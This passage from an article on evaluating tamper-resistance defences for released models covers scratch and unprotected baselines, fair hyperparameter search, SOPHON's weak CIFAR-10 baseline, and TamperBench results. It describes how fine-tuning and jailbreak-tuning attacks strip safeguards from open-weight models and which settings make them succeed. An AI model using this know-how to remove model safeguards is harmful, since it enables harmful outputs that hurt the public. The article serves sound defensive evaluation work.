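| From scratch | 50% | 85% | 70% | 35 points | 0.57 |

A weak attack on the protected model makes the defence look better than it is, as if it had removed the whole advantage of starting from pretrained weights. Tuning the unprotected run badly has the opposite effect and hides protection that the defence gave.

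A badly tuned scratch run is harder to interpret. It exaggerates the gap a defence could close and sets the score for full success too low, so the defence has to hold the attacker to 50% when 60% would have been enough. If the protected model scores above the scratch baseline, as it does here, the defence looks worse than it is. If the protected model scores below it, as in SOPHON's main experiment, the defence gets credit for points the attacker could regain by training a fresh network properly.

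If all three scores drop by ten points, the retained advantage is still 0.40 because the drops cancel. For this measure, tuning all three models with equal care therefore matters more than tuning them perfectly. In practice the drops are rarely equal, and even equal drops don't cancel when the evaluator compares the protected model's score with a fixed danger threshold.

### Describing the attacker first

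The evaluator should write down the attacker's data, compute and skill before any training, because someone who has already seen the curves can easily choose a budget at which the defence looks good. The compute budget should include failed trials, since those use the attacker's compute too. Skill covers what the attacker knows about the defence and which training methods they can use. Skill is easy to underestimate, because people who couldn't design a good method themselves can often download one.

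This description also determines what "from scratch" should mean. For a narrow skill that the restricted data can teach by itself, it means training a new network of any design the attacker could afford. The filtered model is a better reference for knowledge removed from a language model, and the base model is a better reference for refusals. For a large language model, the evaluator can estimate the cost of a new pre-training run without running it, because that cost is only an upper bound. The evaluator should also fine-tune the best alternative public model, since the attacker may switch to it.

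### The same data and an equal search

All the runs need the same restricted examples, and these should differ from the ones the defender used. They also need an equal search over settings, which is not the same as equal settings. Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer on CIFAR-10 at five learning rates, with these results after 20 passes:

| Learning rate | From scratch | Unprotected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
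| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 39.7% | 63.0% | 23.3 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 43.5% | 74.0% | 30.5 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 54.9% | 84.8% | 29.9 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 58.7% | 87.2% | 28.5 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 62.8% | 41.9% | −20.9 |

When both starting points share a learning rate, fine-tuning the released weights can score 30 points higher than training from scratch or score lower, depending on the rate. When each starting point uses its own best rate, the gap is 24.4 points. Deng and colleagues seem to have partly used separate rates in their main experiment. Their stated default is $10^{-4}$, but the 62.7% they report for training from scratch matches the result at $10^{-2}$.

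The fresh network did best at the highest learning rate tested, so a higher one might have done better. When the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the evaluator should widen the range and search again.

The number of trials has to match as well, because the best score from a longer search owes more to luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it. The evaluator can remove this luck by rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The final score should come from test examples that were not used to choose the setting.

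### How well a fresh network can do on CIFAR-10

SOPHON's scratch baseline of 62.7% accuracy is very low for CIFAR-10. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a network from scratch to 94% on an A100, the type of processor Deng and colleagues used for SOPHON. A larger version reached 96% in 46 seconds. According to Jordan, the best published result in 2011 was already 80.5%.

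The two experiments differ in several ways:

- Jordan used a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. It has 2 million weights, compared with CAFormer's 54 million.
- Jordan randomly flipped and shifted the training images to add variety, a step that Deng and colleagues don't mention.
- Jordan averaged the network's answers over six slightly altered copies of each test image. Without this, accuracy was 93.2%.
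- Jordan trained on all 50,000 images, while Deng and colleagues may have used only 25,000.
- Jordan built on years of work by people competing to train quickly on this dataset. An attacker with a new task would have no such recipe.

Most of these differences don't excuse the low baseline, because an attacker who starts from scratch can choose the design and the training method. Jordan's code is public, so using it takes little skill. The speed-ups weren't needed to reach 94%, since the plain version that Jordan started from also reached it, in 45 passes and 18 seconds. The amount of data is a fairer objection, but even if halving the data doubled the number of errors, which is a pessimistic guess, the fresh network would still score about 88%.

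CAFormer without the defence scored 84.8% in the main experiment and at best 90.1% with another optimiser. Compared with a network trained from scratch that scores 94%, the released weights gave the attacker no advantage, and SOPHON's effective reduction falls from 22.1 points to zero. The true gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch is unknown, because better training would probably raise the fine-tuned CAFormer's score too. A large gap would be surprising, since Deng and colleagues say they pre-trained the model on ImageNette, which has only 12,894 training images, about a quarter as many as CIFAR-10.

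CIFAR-10 isn't the only dataset with this problem. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives results for an ordinary convolutional network, apparently trained from random weights, on four of the datasets that Deng and colleagues used:

| Dataset | CAFormer from scratch | CAFormer, unprotected | Convolutional network, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
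| STL-10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The older network beat the unprotected CAFormer on all four datasets, although it may have had more training images and also averaged its predictions over altered test images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. SOPHON may still be good at blocking fine-tuning, but tests on these datasets can't measure how much that hinders an attacker. A restricted task with a few hundred labelled images would be a better test, because a network trained from scratch would do poorly on it.

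### Baselines that lie well apart

The gap between the baselines is all that a defence can remove, so it has to be large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. If $s_P$, $s_S$ and $s_U$ are the standard errors of the three average scores, the standard error of the retained advantage $R$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{s_P^2 + (1-R)^2 s_S^2 + R^2 s_U^2}}{U - S}$$

On MNIST, Deng and colleagues' baselines were 0.6 points apart, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 points over five runs. If a protected model finished halfway between them and varied as much as the fresh network did, the standard error of $R$ would be about 0.25. A measured value of 0.5 would then be compatible with almost any true value from 0 to 1.

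On SVHN the gap was 8.4 points, and the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.01. But the 2017 network scored 3.1 points higher than the unprotected CAFormer, so the CAFormer runs may all have used poor settings. Repeating runs with the same settings only measures random variation and wouldn't reveal this problem. To be usable, a gap must also be larger than any improvement that better tuning could plausibly bring.

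Henderson and colleagues were right to remove the gendered pronouns from their gender task, because a model with random weights had learned the task from only ten examples. An evaluator can run both baselines before building any defence, and change the task if their results are too close. Using fewer examples usually also widens the gap, but the number still has to be realistic for the attacker.

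Changing the task also changes the claim. Henderson and colleagues' result applies only to texts in which pronouns don't give the answer away.

### Training until the curves flatten

Zloczower and colleagues take a simple stopping rule from research on adversarial examples, which is to check that doubling the training no longer improves the attack. The baselines need the same check. On STL-10, the unprotected CAFormer's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.7% in the last five of its 20 training passes, while the fresh CAFormer gained only 0.6 points. Deng and colleagues stopped there, so their unprotected baseline is too low, and the test understates the advantage of starting from the released weights over training a fresh CAFormer.

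The evaluator should publish whole curves, not just endpoints. Zloczower and colleagues measured each run at 21 points, spaced closely at the start and further apart later. They warn that the early points underestimate what a short attack can achieve. The learning rate rises slowly at the start of a long run, whereas someone planning a short run would raise it sooner. The evaluator therefore needs separate short runs to measure attacks with small budgets.

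The results should also include each run's final score. SOPHON gives an average and a standard deviation for its five Adagrad runs, so readers have to infer how many escaped the defence. A list of the five scores would have shown this.

An evaluator should also measure general ability along the same curves, using several tests because no single one can replace all the others. Hossain and colleagues looked at attacks that reduced a model's general knowledge score by at least a tenth. Scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. But scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to general knowledge, so an evaluator worried about biology should test those skills directly.

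A weak model can also look well defended. After the attacks, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. The protected model and its unprotected baseline therefore have to come from the same original model.

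### Claims that failed a second test

Small changes in testing have overturned earlier results. Tamirisa and colleagues said in 2024 that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and RepNoise's developers also reported strong resistance. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks on both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, the original conclusions failed when the attack used other random seeds or different training code, and changes to the learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data could have the same effect.

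An attacker needs little skill to change the seed or the training code. Running the program again changes the seed, and most attackers will use their own code instead of the defender's. Two programs for the same training method can differ in details such as how they shuffle the examples. An evaluator should therefore use several seeds and at least two independent programs. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to "more constrained, well-defined, and rigorously examined threat models".

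### What TamperBench adds

TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' 2026 test of 21 models against nine attacks, makes a thorough search for attack settings part of the standard procedure. For each pair of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to pick promising settings for the next one. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the length of training from 16 to 1,024 steps, and other settings, such as the prompt format. One attack needed too much compute to tune, so it ran with fixed settings.

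Hossain and colleagues kept the trial with the highest harmfulness on StrongREJECT among those that stayed within the limit on lost general knowledge, measured with the MMLU-Pro test. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. It averaged 0.84 across the models, only slightly higher than the 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning.

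Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four of these (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which they give this comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

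A defence can look much more effective against a weak attack than it is against a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the training data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models. Tuning did usually reduce the damage to general ability, so a fair evaluator should search over the defence's settings as well as the attacker's.

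TamperBench compares defended models only with undefended ones, not with models trained from scratch. A randomly initialised network would add little to a test of refusals, but the benchmark's 21 models include base models, which come close to the baseline that such a test needs. Every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under the most effective attack on it, whether it was a base model or a finished assistant.

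TAR looks less effective once the baseline includes other models an attacker can download. Its developers' protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached about 0.76 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.88 for the undefended assistant, so the apparent reduction is 0.12. But an attacker who downloads the Llama-3-8B base model can reach at least 0.86, which makes the effective reduction at most 0.02. The base model is a little less convenient. In a hand check of ten answers from each model after an attack, the assistant replied directly in all ten and the base model in five.

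The protected model also scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of the loss came from formatting, because the model failed to give the letter of its answer in 22% of its responses. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model mark the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%. Evaluators should check for formatting errors before concluding that a defence has destroyed knowledge.

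### What developers disclose

According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public documents did not suggest that developers of open-weight models were testing comprehensively for the risks that remain once someone removes the safeguards. For example, Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. This describes the situation in July 2025, a month before OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss, and practice may have changed since. Casper and colleagues add that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much compute this took. Without those details, outsiders can't build a comparable filtered model or estimate its cost.

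Disclosure matters because outsiders often can't run the unprotected baseline. A developer who protects a new model before release can't publish the unprotected version for comparison without making the defence pointless, so either the developer or a tester with private access has to run that baseline and publish the result. Academic papers don't have this problem because they test defences on models that are already public.

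### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that sorts photographs by subject, and wants to stop people from retraining it to guess which of five ethnic groups a person belongs to. Random guessing would score 20%. The assumed attacker has 5,000 labelled photographs and 100 processor-hours, knows about the defence and can use any public code. These figures are invented.

| | From scratch | Unprotected | Protected |
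|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Three network designs | Released model | Protected model, whole or with some layers reset |
| Labelled photographs | 5,000 | The same 5,000 | The same 5,000 |
| Settings tried | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passes per run, with no gain in the second half | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| Processor-hours, including failed trials | 60 | 23 | 90 |
| Accuracy after 15 passes | 47% | 84% | 24% |
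| Final accuracy in five new runs | 57, 58, 58, 58, 59% | 83, 84, 84, 84, 85% | 41, 70, 72, 73, 74% |
| Average of the five | 58% | 84% | 66% |
| Sorting by subject, before retraining | – | 95% | 93% |
| A new permitted task, after retraining | 62% | 88% | 81% |

The baselines are 26 points apart and vary by two points between runs, so the test can measure a defence. An evaluator who stopped after 15 passes would have reported that the defence was a complete success, but by the end, four of the five runs on the protected model had beaten the best network trained from scratch. The retained advantage is 0.31 on average and 0.58 for the best runs, and the second figure matters because an attacker will keep the best model. The whole attack costs $270 at $3 per processor-hour.

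Suppose the developer also fine-tunes the best other public model on the same photographs, and it reaches 70%. Even a perfect defence would then leave the attacker only four points worse off than this one does.

The attacker partly succeeds. For an attacker with these resources, the defence lowers the best accuracy from 85% to 74%, but it also lowers honest users' results by seven points when they retrain the model for a new task. A developer who thinks 80% accuracy would be dangerous could count this as useful protection as long as no other public model reaches that level, but a developer who thinks 70% would be dangerous should not rely on it.
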